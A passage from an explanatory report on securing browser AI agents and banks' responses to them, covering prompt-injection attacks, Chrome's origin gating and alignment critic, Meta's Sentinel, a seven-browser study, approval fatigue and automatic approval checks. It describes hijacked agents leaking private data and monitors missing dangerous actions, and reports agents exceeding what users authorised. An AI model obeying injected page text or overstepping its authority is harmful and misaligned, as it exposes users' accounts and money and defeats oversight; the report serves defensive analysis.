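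OpenAI gave Atlas a logged-out mode, in which the agent worked without the user's saved cookies and accounts, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. In this mode, the agent could still do tasks such as looking up train times. If it were hijacked, it could open pages and fill in forms, but it could not read the user's mail or order with a saved card, because it would not be signed in to any website.

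Logged-out mode helps protect against web pages that tell an agent to fetch private data for an attacker, because an agent that isn't logged in to any accounts has little private data to fetch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model resisted this kind of attack in only 67% of test cases, compared with 95% for a broader set of planted instructions. These tests left out OpenAI's monitors and confirmations.

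Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) reported that users could decide site by site whether the agent logged in. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, recommended logged-out mode for any task that did not need an account, and logged-in mode for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), Willison called logged-out mode "very smart" but repeated his objection to leaving security decisions to users.

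Users also had to remember to turn the logged-in setting off. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that it stayed on after they enabled it. Someone who used it to order groceries on Monday might still have it on when the agent read an unfamiliar forum on Tuesday.

Users can limit which accounts an agent can reach by running it in a separate browser profile, because each profile has its own cookies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* gained such profiles in March 2026, according to its release notes. Other browsers also offer profiles, so the method outlasted Atlas.

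If the profile is signed in only to a supermarket, a hijacked agent can reach the user's grocery orders and anything else the supermarket's site shows, such as a home address. But the user can easily undo this separation. If the supermarket emails a login code and the user opens their mailbox in the same profile to read it, the agent can reach the mailbox too.

### Signing in without showing the model the password

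A password is more useful to an attacker than one hijacked session, because the attacker can use it from their own computer after the agent has finished. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the Claude extension and Atlas's agent could both read a password typed into a web page, even though the screen showed only dots. Once the model has read a password, a hostile page can try to make the model repeat it elsewhere.

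Password managers can keep passwords from a browser agent by filling in the login themselves. Anthropic says that with 1Password for Claude, passwords and one-time codes never enter the model's context. The feature is for macOS users, and company administrators can control it.

Meta keeps the credentials a user gives Muse in secure storage, including any that the user types into Muse's browser. Muse can use them without seeing them. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports that the system substitutes surrogate tokens for the real credentials.

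Muse can also pay through Link, a Stripe payment service that creates a card number that works only once. The fake Walmart shop that fooled Comet received the user's saved card, which a thief could have used again. A one-time card would have limited the theft to a single payment.

OpenAI's Operator used an older solution called takeover mode. The agent handed control to the user whenever a site required login or payment details, and OpenAI did not collect or screenshot what the user entered. This kept passwords from the model, but the user had to be present for every login.

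All these methods protect the password but not the signed-in session. After 1Password has signed Claude in to a shop, a hijacked Claude can do anything there that the shop and Claude's other rules allow. The resignation letter attack didn't need a password because the agent already had access to the mailbox.

Access can also be limited within an account. Meta lets users choose whether Muse may only read their email or may also send it. Permissions can cover one task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). An agent with read-only access could not have sent the resignation letter, but it could still have read a password-reset link and typed it into an attacker's website. A developer therefore also has to control where the agent can send what it has read.

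### How Chrome confines an agent to its task

Google published a design for this in December 2025. Suppose a user asks Chrome to add the ingredients from a recipe page to a cart at an online supermarket. The planner, Google's main Gemini model, reads the recipe and proposes an action. Parker treats the planner as inherently vulnerable to prompt injection because it reads web pages, so the design adds checks that do not read them.

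A gating function selects the origins relevant to the task, without access to any untrusted page content, and classes each as read-only or read-writable. The agent may read from both kinds but may click and type only on read-writable origins. For this task, the recipe site would be read-only and the supermarket read-writable. An advertisement from an unrelated origin would never reach the planner, even if it appeared in the middle of the recipe.

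The planner might then propose adding a bag of flour to the cart. Google's second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks a description of this action against the user's request. Chrome carries out the action if the critic approves it. If the critic vetoes it, the planner gets feedback and tries another plan. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

An attacker could plant instructions in a reader comment below the recipe. Because the comment comes from the recipe site's own origin, the planner sees it and may be hijacked. The table shows how Google's design would handle several things the attacker might try.

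| Action the hijacked planner proposes | What the design does |
|---|---|
| Open the user's webmail | Refuses, because groceries do not require email |
| Post the user's home address in a recipe comment | Refuses, because the recipe site is read-only |
| Open a new web address with private data written into it | Refuses, because a fixed check allows only known, public addresses |
| Add a gift card to the cart | The critic should veto it, because a gift card is not an ingredient |
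| Choose the attacker's brand of flour | Probably allows it |
| Pay for the order | Tries to pause for the user |

The attacker can still influence the shopping, but the worst outcomes require getting past a check that never read the comment.

Chrome launched with only part of this design. Parker wrote that the first version tracked only the read-writable set, because Google needed to see how the limits affected real tasks. The planner could therefore still read an embedded advertisement from another origin. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome's agent a few weeks later and found that it read such content.

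Google restated the design in August 2026. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) wrote that Chrome limits the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task" and requires human approval for high-stakes actions. He did not distinguish origins the agent may read from those where it may act, so it is unclear whether Chrome now uses the read-only set.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner also question how Chrome decides that an origin is relevant, and how well that decision would withstand malicious input. The agent's actions are easier to judge when the user's request is narrow. If a user asks for an out-of-office reply, the critic has a good reason to veto a resignation letter, even though both actions take place in the mailbox. But almost any email could serve a request to deal with the user's inbox.

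Wang and colleagues tested such limits with SOPGuard, an academic prototype that enforces the same-origin policy on the agent in BrowserOS. They report that it worked with only a small delay and preserved the agent's usefulness, but Chrome has to handle a much wider range of websites and requests than a test can include.

### Meta's Sentinel

Nothing Muse does reaches the internet without approval from a separate agent, Sentinel. Both run on the user's virtual machine in Meta's cloud, but Meta keeps them apart at the system level. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user. It first looks for an existing policy that authorises the action, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE.

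Chrome's critic compares an action with the user's current request, whereas Sentinel compares it with permissions the user has already given. The difference would matter if a user who had given Muse standing permission to email their accountant asked it only for a recipe, and a hostile page made it send the accountant false instructions. The standing permission would appear to cover the email, but a check against the current request could stop it because the email has nothing to do with a recipe.

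Permissions also suit Muse better because it can pursue a goal for days while the user is away, so there may be no single request to compare each action against. Users can look up and withdraw a permission, which is harder to do with a model's judgement about relevance. As a further safeguard, Meta has Muse check with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email.

Sentinel controls what leaves the virtual machine, so it would not have stopped Muse from reading private messages in Android notifications. Mathrubhumi reports that prompt injections sometimes got past Meta's safeguards in tests before the launch.

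### What seven browsers let their agents do

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how much access browser makers actually gave their agents. They built web pages about a fictional person named Alice and the animals she liked, put some of the pages on different origins, and asked each agent about what the pages said. They also asked the agents to type into forms, read passwords and run code. The table shows results from early 2026, with Atlas in agent mode.

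| Browser or extension | Reads embedded content from another origin | Reads another site's tab | Reads hidden passwords | Types into pages | Runs its own code in pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
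| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |

The first four opened ways around the same-origin policy, because a successful prompt injection could make them read embedded content from another origin and type it into a page.

In the researchers' working attack on Atlas, one page embedded a second page from another origin. When the researchers asked for a summary, the agent copied private content from the inner page into a form on the outer one. The attack also worked in the other direction, which is probably more dangerous because many sensitive sites do not let other sites embed them, but plenty of pages embed advertisements. For Chrome, Claude and Comet, the researchers found the conditions for an attack but did not develop a working injection, though they had not tried very hard to.

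Claude was the only agent that could run its own JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, including inside embedded pages from other origins. An attacker who hijacked it could therefore run code as well as click and type. For this reason, Roesner and Kohlbrenner cautioned users on their project page against the Claude extension in particular.

Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer, according to the University of Washington. Firefox carried the least risk, but its agent could do little more than summarise the main text of a page when the user clicked a button. Edge was a partial exception because its agent, Copilot, could read every open tab. But Copilot could not type into a page, so a hostile site had no direct way to collect what Copilot had read.

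Memory can also carry information between sites without any planted instructions. Suppose an agent reads a fake bank's page and saves its phone number. Weeks later, the user asks for their bank's number and gets the fake one. The researchers found that agents sometimes mixed up information from different pages. OpenAI turned off memory when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, to keep attackers from stealing the information stored there.

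Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings and gave responses that Roesner and Kohlbrenner called thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack, although the researchers describe their attack on Atlas as a full proof of concept. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper went to press. The university later said that Perplexity had also declined the report. Trail of Bits published its own findings without naming products because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure.

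Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended that people avoid these browsers for now. Their results support more caution about the four most capable agents than about Firefox's summaries. Browser makers may have changed their products since the tests.

### Asking the user, and making the user watch

A check based on origins cannot determine whether the user wants a large bag of flour or a small one, so developers have the agent ask the user about decisions like that. OpenAI wanted Operator to ask for confirmation before finalising any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. OpenAI also applied watch mode to email and financial services.

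By July 2025, once ChatGPT agent had entered a sensitive account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task and paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. In Atlas, the user had to keep the agent's tab active.

The day after Atlas launched, Willison tried it on GitHub and on a bank's website. Both times he switched to another application, and the agent kept working. His test was informal, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem later. Even when watch mode works, the software can detect only that the tab is open, not whether the user is looking at it.

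OpenAI has published rates for how often its agents asked users for confirmation when they should have. In May 2025, the newer version of Operator asked in 94% of these cases, compared with 92% for the earlier version, and it asked before every financial transaction in the test set. In July, ChatGPT agent asked in 91% of cases, which OpenAI considered an underestimate. It asked before every financial transaction and every change to document permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI has since replaced both products, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

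They also concern an agent making mistakes that no attacker caused. A page that hijacks the model can tell it that no confirmation is needed, as the "mailbox hygiene" email told Claude. The confirmation then fails unless something other than the model triggers it.

Some developers required user approval less often. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that Comet didn't have ChatGPT agent's approval steps and worked on its own once the user had started a task.

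### What people do with permission requests

A confirmation prevents harm only if the agent asks and the user refuses. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless.

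Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This decline is a sign of approval fatigue. The early figure matters as much, because most testers approved the dangerous command even before they had much reason to be tired. Asking less often would help a little, but typical users would still not review requests carefully.

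These results cast doubt on OpenAI's estimate that Operator's safeguards, mainly confirmations, cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. The estimate is plausible only if users notice nearly every mistake the agent shows them. If an agent asks for confirmation 94% of the time and users refuse 13.6% of harmful actions, confirmations prevent about 13% of those actions. If the agent always asked, that would rise only to 13.6%.

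Browser users would probably catch more harmful actions than Anthropic's testers did. A message to the wrong person is easier to spot than a dangerous line of code, and people may take more care with their own money than with a test project. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make automatic approval the default. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that confirmations work reliably, but its failure rate is a poor estimate of how often they fail in a browser.

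Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when they were short of time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it on purpose. For example, a hostile page might make the agent request approval for twenty harmless actions before a harmful one.

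Even an attentive user may lack the information to decide whether to approve an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that this information may lie outside the action itself. Suppose an agent asks to pay an electricity bill of $84. The amount and the company's name look right, but the account number came from a tampered email. The user would be more likely to notice the problem if the request also showed that the account number differed from last month's.

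### Letting software approve

Anthropic has responded by having software make most of these decisions. Claude's browser side panel now runs as part of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks, and its default mode is "Automatically approve". In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the same approach would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

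As with Claude Duet, a separate check compares Claude's actions with what the user asked for before Claude submits a form, sends a message or downloads a file. If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about each step. Users can also choose to approve actions manually, or to skip both approvals and the automatic check.

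Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage version for coding. A fast filter first flags any action that might be dangerous. It is set to flag too many actions rather than too few, and it flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in real work by Anthropic's staff. A slower stage then reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of them, which reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% of harmless actions.

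This extra reasoning also let dangerous actions through more often. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user had authorised. The fast filter missed 6.6% of them, and the two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the two stages could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user.

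Anthropic's coding check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but nothing the agent has read or said. Planted text therefore cannot reach the check directly, and a hijacked agent cannot influence the check by justifying its actions. The browser version also receives the latest screenshot. Click coordinates mean little without a picture of the page, so the screenshot helps the check identify what a button does, but it also exposes the check to text an attacker has put on the page. Google's critic avoids that exposure, but it has to judge each action from a description.

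In the experiment with 1,053 testers, automatic approval blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed only six that they stopped. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

Weaker evidence from real coding sessions supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

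Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, including in a browser. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models with automatic approval on. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without it, so we can't learn much from this result about how much automatic approval helps. The difference was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the browser for all the models, so these rates don't measure either company's extension.

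Wording that gets past an automatic check can work against every user, whereas a thousand human reviewers will make different mistakes. Outside testing helps. After the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the coding check and Anthropic strengthened it in response, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic still advises users to watch closely, or to switch to manual approval, when a task involves money, messages sent in their name or important files. Claude Code users do seem to review plans carefully. They reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, but only 3% of requests to take a single action. They may reject plans partly because they dislike the approach, but that still requires reading the plan.

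In manual mode, the Claude extension begins by presenting a plan that lists the websites it would use, and it must ask again before using any others. A user who approves a plan for a recipe site and a supermarket sets much the same boundary as Chrome's gating function would, and does so in a single decision before the agent has read anything hostile.

Chrome sometimes asks the user to complete the final step of a payment instead of approving it. This takes a little more effort, but the user sees the total and delivery address on the shop's own page. An approval box shows only what the agent's software reports about the purchase. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out.

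## Banks and shops that shut agents out

A bank can block an agent even if the developer lets it open the bank's website and the user approves the payment. Several large banks blocked agents in October 2026, and Amazon has been trying to keep Perplexity's agent out of its shop since 2025.

The rules a developer builds into its agent apply on every website the agent visits, but only to that developer's product. Anthropic, for example, can ban share trading for Claude but not for Comet. A bank can set rules for every company's agents, but only on its own site, and it can enforce them only against agents it recognises.

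A user's consent satisfies an ask-first rule, but Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that most banks require people to log in to their accounts themselves. A customer of such a bank who gives an agent their password has therefore permitted something that the bank has not.

A site that detects an agent can block it or sue its developer. It can also allow the agent and make the customer responsible for whatever the agent does.

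### October 2026, bank by bank

Meta's launch of Muse in September apparently triggered the banks' moves to restrict AI agents, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Muse can connect to a user's financial accounts through Plaid, a company that passes data from banks to apps. Banks worried that customers would go further and give such agents their passwords.

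JPMorgan Chase was the first to speak, when its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts on 13 October that letting in "just any outside agent" was too risky for clients and the bank (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). A spokeswoman said the bank does not let third parties obtain customers' credentials and log in on their behalf, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*.

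Bank of America's position is less clear. Axios and the Financial Times reported that it was restricting agents. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC it was working with AI providers to make sure a person authorises any money leaving an account.

Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on 24 November, let customers use AI agents at their own risk. The bank's notice, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, only reserves the right to restrict or block certain AI tools, although the law firm Jones Walker lists Wells Fargo among the banks that block agents.

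| Institution | Agents that log in as the customer | What it allows or plans instead |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them when it detects them | Read-only data through open banking providers |
| Citi | Does not permit them | Read-only data through certain open banking providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Is building connections that cannot move money |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks third-party agents | No alternative reported |
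| Bank of America | Reportedly restricts them | Wants a person to authorise money leaving |
| Wells Fargo | Allows them at the customer's risk, but may block them | Read-only data through open banking connections |

Of these companies, only Schwab has given a number. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it was blocking "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. National Law Review describes these as attempts to move money, but other reports describe them only as attempts to log in. Wurster thought the number was low because few people use agents for their finances. The number leaves out any attempts that Schwab failed to notice.

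Canadian banks followed within days. RBC, BMO and TD said they block personal AI agents or do not permit them, and CIBC said it does not support agents opening accounts directly, according to The Canadian Press' *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). Scotiabank said it would limit agents, while National Bank was still watching developments.

### What the reports established

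On 22 October Axios reported that banks had found unapproved agents inside customer accounts. Its unnamed sources said that customers had generally let these agents in with their own login details, and that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

Reuters confirmed less than Axios reported. Its two sources said that major banks were blocking agents from operating in accounts and making transactions, but it attributed the claim about agents exceeding their instructions to Axios (Reuters, in Dunya News, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, 2026). Morgan Stanley, one of the banks in the Axios story, told Axios it had not seen any "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

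A bank that saw an agent phone its call centre would have trouble knowing whether the agent had disobeyed anyone, because the bank sees what the agent does but not what the customer asked for. The customer might have told the agent to sort out a disputed charge, or made a request so broad that a phone call was a reasonable step. The agent might also have made a mistake or followed planted instructions. Bank staff could accurately say little more than that the agent "appeared to act independently".

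Gulf News said there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money through the activity that Axios and Reuters described. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people have used agents this way for long. Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026) later repeated a story of an agent that reset a customer's password, changed the transfer settings and moved $100,000 without full approval. The article does not name the bank, the customer or the agent, so the story is weak evidence that this has happened.

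### Why a bank cannot easily tell who is acting

Suppose a bank receives three payments of $84 from the same account. The customer entered the first by hand, an agent made the second at the customer's request, and an agent hijacked by a tampered electricity bill made the third. Each came from a session that began with the right password, and the bank has no separate record of what the agent did.

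Two industry leaders warned at a conference in June that banks designed their fraud and identity checks for people (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). A bank can look for unusual devices or inhuman typing, but Jones Walker points out that many agents run in browsers stripped of identifying information and may imitate human typing and clicking. A one-time code doesn't stop an agent if the customer gives it the code.

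Where the agent runs may matter more. Muse works from Meta's cloud, so its requests probably reach a bank from a data centre instead of the customer's home. The Claude extension runs in the customer's own browser, on a computer the bank already recognises. The October bans may therefore catch Muse much more often than they catch browser extensions.

Detection also has to be very accurate, because most visitors are people. Suppose agents make 1,000 of a bank's million daily logins, and the bank's detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It would block 900 agents and 9,990 human customers, so only about one in twelve blocked sessions would belong to an agent.

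American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports a survey in which 52% of banks could not tell good agent traffic from bad, compared with about 40% across industries. Darwinium, which ran the survey, sells fraud detection and so has an interest in the problem looking large, but Axios's sources also said that many banks cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's actions in that user's account.

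### Read-only connections

Banks can avoid part of this problem by giving agents a separate, read-only connection. Typically, the customer signs in on the bank's page and agrees to share certain data. The bank then issues a token, a kind of limited key, which the agent's software sends with each request. With this token, the bank's servers will return the balance but reject a transfer, even if a hostile page has led the agent to attempt one.

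The bank can also see which service is connecting, and the customer can withdraw access without changing a password. A hijacked agent could still leak the customer's balances and transactions.

Mother Jones reports that many users give Plaid their bank login, while others authorise it through the bank's own portal. JPMorgan previously fought Plaid and similar companies over software that logged in with customers' passwords and copied data from their accounts.

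US regulators tried to settle that dispute in October 2024 with an open banking rule. It required banks to give third parties authorised by customers free access to those customers' data through dedicated connections. Bank trade groups sued, a federal court blocked enforcement, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is now rewriting the rule. The new version may determine whether banks can charge for access and whether an agent can count as a customer's authorised representative.

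Schwab is building its connections with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools. The agents could check balances and do research. Schwab has to use the permissions it grants to keep the connections read-only, because MCP does not impose that limit.

### Scalable Capital's middle course

A bank can also give agents limited access. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Hong reports that the assistants could analyse portfolios, set up savings plans and, with the user's approval, place trades. They could not make payments or withdraw money.

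Under this arrangement, an attacker who hijacks the assistant cannot send the customer's savings directly to another account. The attacker could still propose a bad trade, such as buying a little-known share that the attacker owns and wants to sell at a higher price. The customer would have to approve the trade, which offers some protection, but Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers showed that people often approve things they shouldn't.

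The arrangement also shows that a developer and a bank can have good reason to set different rules. Anthropic bans its browser extension from trading shares on any site, yet Claude could place trades through Scalable. In a browser, Claude has to identify which button places an order, and the bank may not know that an agent is clicking. Through Scalable's connection, the bank knows it is dealing with an assistant and can refuse any type of request it hasn't chosen to support.

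### Poppy and agents that identify themselves

Building a separate connection to every bank and shop would take years. In October 2026 Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI customer service agents, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. It is an open standard under which agents identify themselves to businesses and customers choose whether an agent may view an account, change it or both, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*.

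The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes how an agent would visit a company's website. The agent first finds out what the company offers to agents. It can start as a guest, which may be enough to check whether a product is in stock. If it needs an account, the customer signs in on the company's page or uses credentials already set up with the agent, then grants read-only or write access. The company decides whether the agent should use its ordinary web pages, a connection for software, or the company's own AI agent.

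In a demonstration, Muse used Poppy to get a mortgage preapproval letter for an executive at the lender Rocket. OpenAI, Visa and 33 other organisations have joined as design partners. The health data company HealthEx (2026) joined on 13 November and expected to start testing its first uses with partners later that year, so Poppy was not yet an established standard.

If legitimate agents identified themselves, a bank could give each one its own limits and keep a record of what it did. The bank could also be stricter with agents that did not identify themselves, since their users would have an approved alternative. Banks would still need to detect unidentified agents, because criminals would not identify theirs.

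Identification does not solve prompt injection. A hijacked Muse would still truthfully identify itself as Muse acting for a particular customer. If the customer had granted write access, the bank would have little reason to question a fraudulent request. Poppy's developers may later add limits on specific actions and a way to pay without sharing card details. The limits on actions would protect better against a hijack than identification, because a bank could refuse any payment to a new recipient, even from an agent it recognised.

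### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly accessing customers' accounts through Comet, which can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon said this created security risks and that Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

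In March 2026 a federal judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity's agent broke a US computer fraud law and temporarily barred it from Amazon's platform. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban. It was the first federal appeals court to consider whether agents can legally use a platform on a user's behalf, according to *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* in The Indian Express.

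The court based its decision on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. It held that the user had, not Perplexity, because Comet needs a user's direction to shop there. It added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

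The court that ended Amazon's injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claims and should not have a ban while the case continues. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes further than the ruling in concluding that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agent traffic. Amazon can still argue its case in the lower court. It also still tells agents that unauthorised access violates the Conditions of Use its customers accepted, and National Law Review reports that Amazon has technically blocked Muse.

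The ruling therefore makes it harder to treat a developer as a hacker when a customer has sent the agent, but it does not require a shop or bank to let the agent in. It also leaves open the difficult case of a hijacked agent, because the court relied on the fact that the user was directing Comet, and a hijacked agent no longer follows the user's directions.

### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

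Agents that a bank blocks from logging in can still spend its money by paying by card in a shop. The bank may then see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A panel discussed this problem at a banking conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

Many banks hold customers liable for what their AI agents do. Wells Fargo's terms allow it to treat an AI tool's requests as if they came directly from the customer. Under JPMorgan's updated agreement, customers who give an agent access will be treated as having authorised everything it does from 1 January 2027. Citi adopted similar terms in November, as did Citizens and PNC, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Citi's customers don't take on this extra liability when they use the bank's own AI tools.

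Some shops have taken the same approach. Target now treats purchases by agents as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). Banks' warnings do not automatically override federal consumer protection law, according to the same article.

Regulation E, a federal rule, helps decide who bears the loss from an unauthorised electronic payment. Jones Walker argues that it assumes a "person" made the payment, whether the customer or someone else. Suppose the hijacked agent sends the $84 for the electricity bill to a thief. The bank can argue, as one of Reuters' industry sources did, that the customer authorised the agent by handing over a password. The customer can reply that letting an agent into an account is different from approving every payment it makes.

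Nobody has settled which argument is right. Lawyers expect the question to reach the courts, according to *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026). FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reported that a Treasury nominee declined to say at a Senate hearing in November who should be responsible for a transfer made by a rogue agent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told a House committee in September that AI companies should be liable for what they build.

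Making the customer pay for every loss is a poor solution, because the customer can take only some of the steps that would prevent one. Customers can choose a safer agent and give it less access, but only the developer can make the agent harder to hijack, and only the bank can delay a suspicious transfer. Developers and banks have less reason to do these things if the customer always bears the loss.

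A fairer rule might depend on how the agent got access to the account. If a bank offered an approved route with limited access and the customer gave the agent a password instead, the customer could reasonably bear more of the loss. National Law Review similarly advises banks that offering an approved route would strengthen their argument that sharing a password was unreasonable. If the customer used the approved route and a hostile page still hijacked the agent, the developer and the bank would be better placed than the customer to pay.

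Any such rule requires evidence of what the customer asked for. The developer may have the conversation and the bank has a record of the payment, but neither has both. FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides* reports that two bank trade groups have asked for guides to help banks establish which system is acting, what it is authorised to do and what records exist.

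### Safety, deposits and advertising

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move money from checking accounts paying about 0.1% interest to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. A customer with $10,000 would gain $320 to $490 a year. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

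Perplexity similarly accuses Amazon of wanting to block Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the advertising on its site. Schwab's Wurster gave both kinds of reason when he said his firm blocks agents because it wants control over "authentication and the experience". Several banks are also building their own agents.

The banks reply that they are protecting customers' money. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, wrote in November that a successful prompt injection could let a fraudster empty an account, and that models' resistance to such attacks was "not nearly good enough". Whether their resistance is good enough depends on the agent. Suppose an agent with access to a $10,000 account encounters one hostile page every ten years, and every successful hijack empties the account.

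| Attack success rate | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| 0.08% (Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards, Anthropic's figure) | $0.80 |
| 11.2% (Claude extension, August 2025) | $112 |
| 42.9% (agent running on GPT-5.4, in *DTap*'s test) | $429 |

The extra interest is worth far more than the expected loss with the best of these agents, but the loss could cancel out the gain with the worst. The rates come from different tests, and criminals would probably plant more attacks once agents could move money, so the true losses might be much higher. A bank that cannot tell one agent from another has to set a single rule for all of them, including agents that nobody has tested. This is a good reason to set a strict rule now and let well-tested agents do more once banks can identify them.

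Some supporters of agents accept part of this argument. David Sacks, a technology investor quoted in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), said banks should support agents that customers direct, but he called read-only access "a sensible interim step" and full access with a customer's credentials a different category of risk. He gave American Express as a good example because Muse users can grant, limit and withdraw the company's authorised connection.

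The safety argument may be right even if banks also have a commercial motive, but that motive is a reason to ask whether a narrower rule would protect customers equally well. For example, a bank could let agents move money only between accounts the customer owns and has registered in person or by phone. A thief would gain little from hijacking such an agent, and the customer could still use it to move savings to a bank that pays more interest. So far JPMorgan and Citi allow outside agents only to read account data, and Schwab plans to do the same.

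## Whether restricting release reduces harm overall

If a bank blocks AI agents, some customers will pay their bills by hand, but others may give their password to an agent the bank fails to detect. Similarly, a developer that withholds an agent prevents every hijack of that agent, but this reduces harm overall only if the people who wanted the agent don't do something riskier instead.

### Three policies and who defends them

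The strictest policy is to withhold browser agents until they are much safer. "Browser agents aren't ready for the public," David Kohlbrenner said in the University of Washington's account of his study with Franziska Roesner. He advised even fairly savvy users not to trust an agent in a browser that holds their email or bank credentials, though he thought agents might become trustworthy in time. The wait could be long because, according to the university, there is no clear way yet to fix the problems the study found while keeping the browsers' capabilities. Microsoft, whose Edge was among the browsers tested, funded part of the research through gifts.

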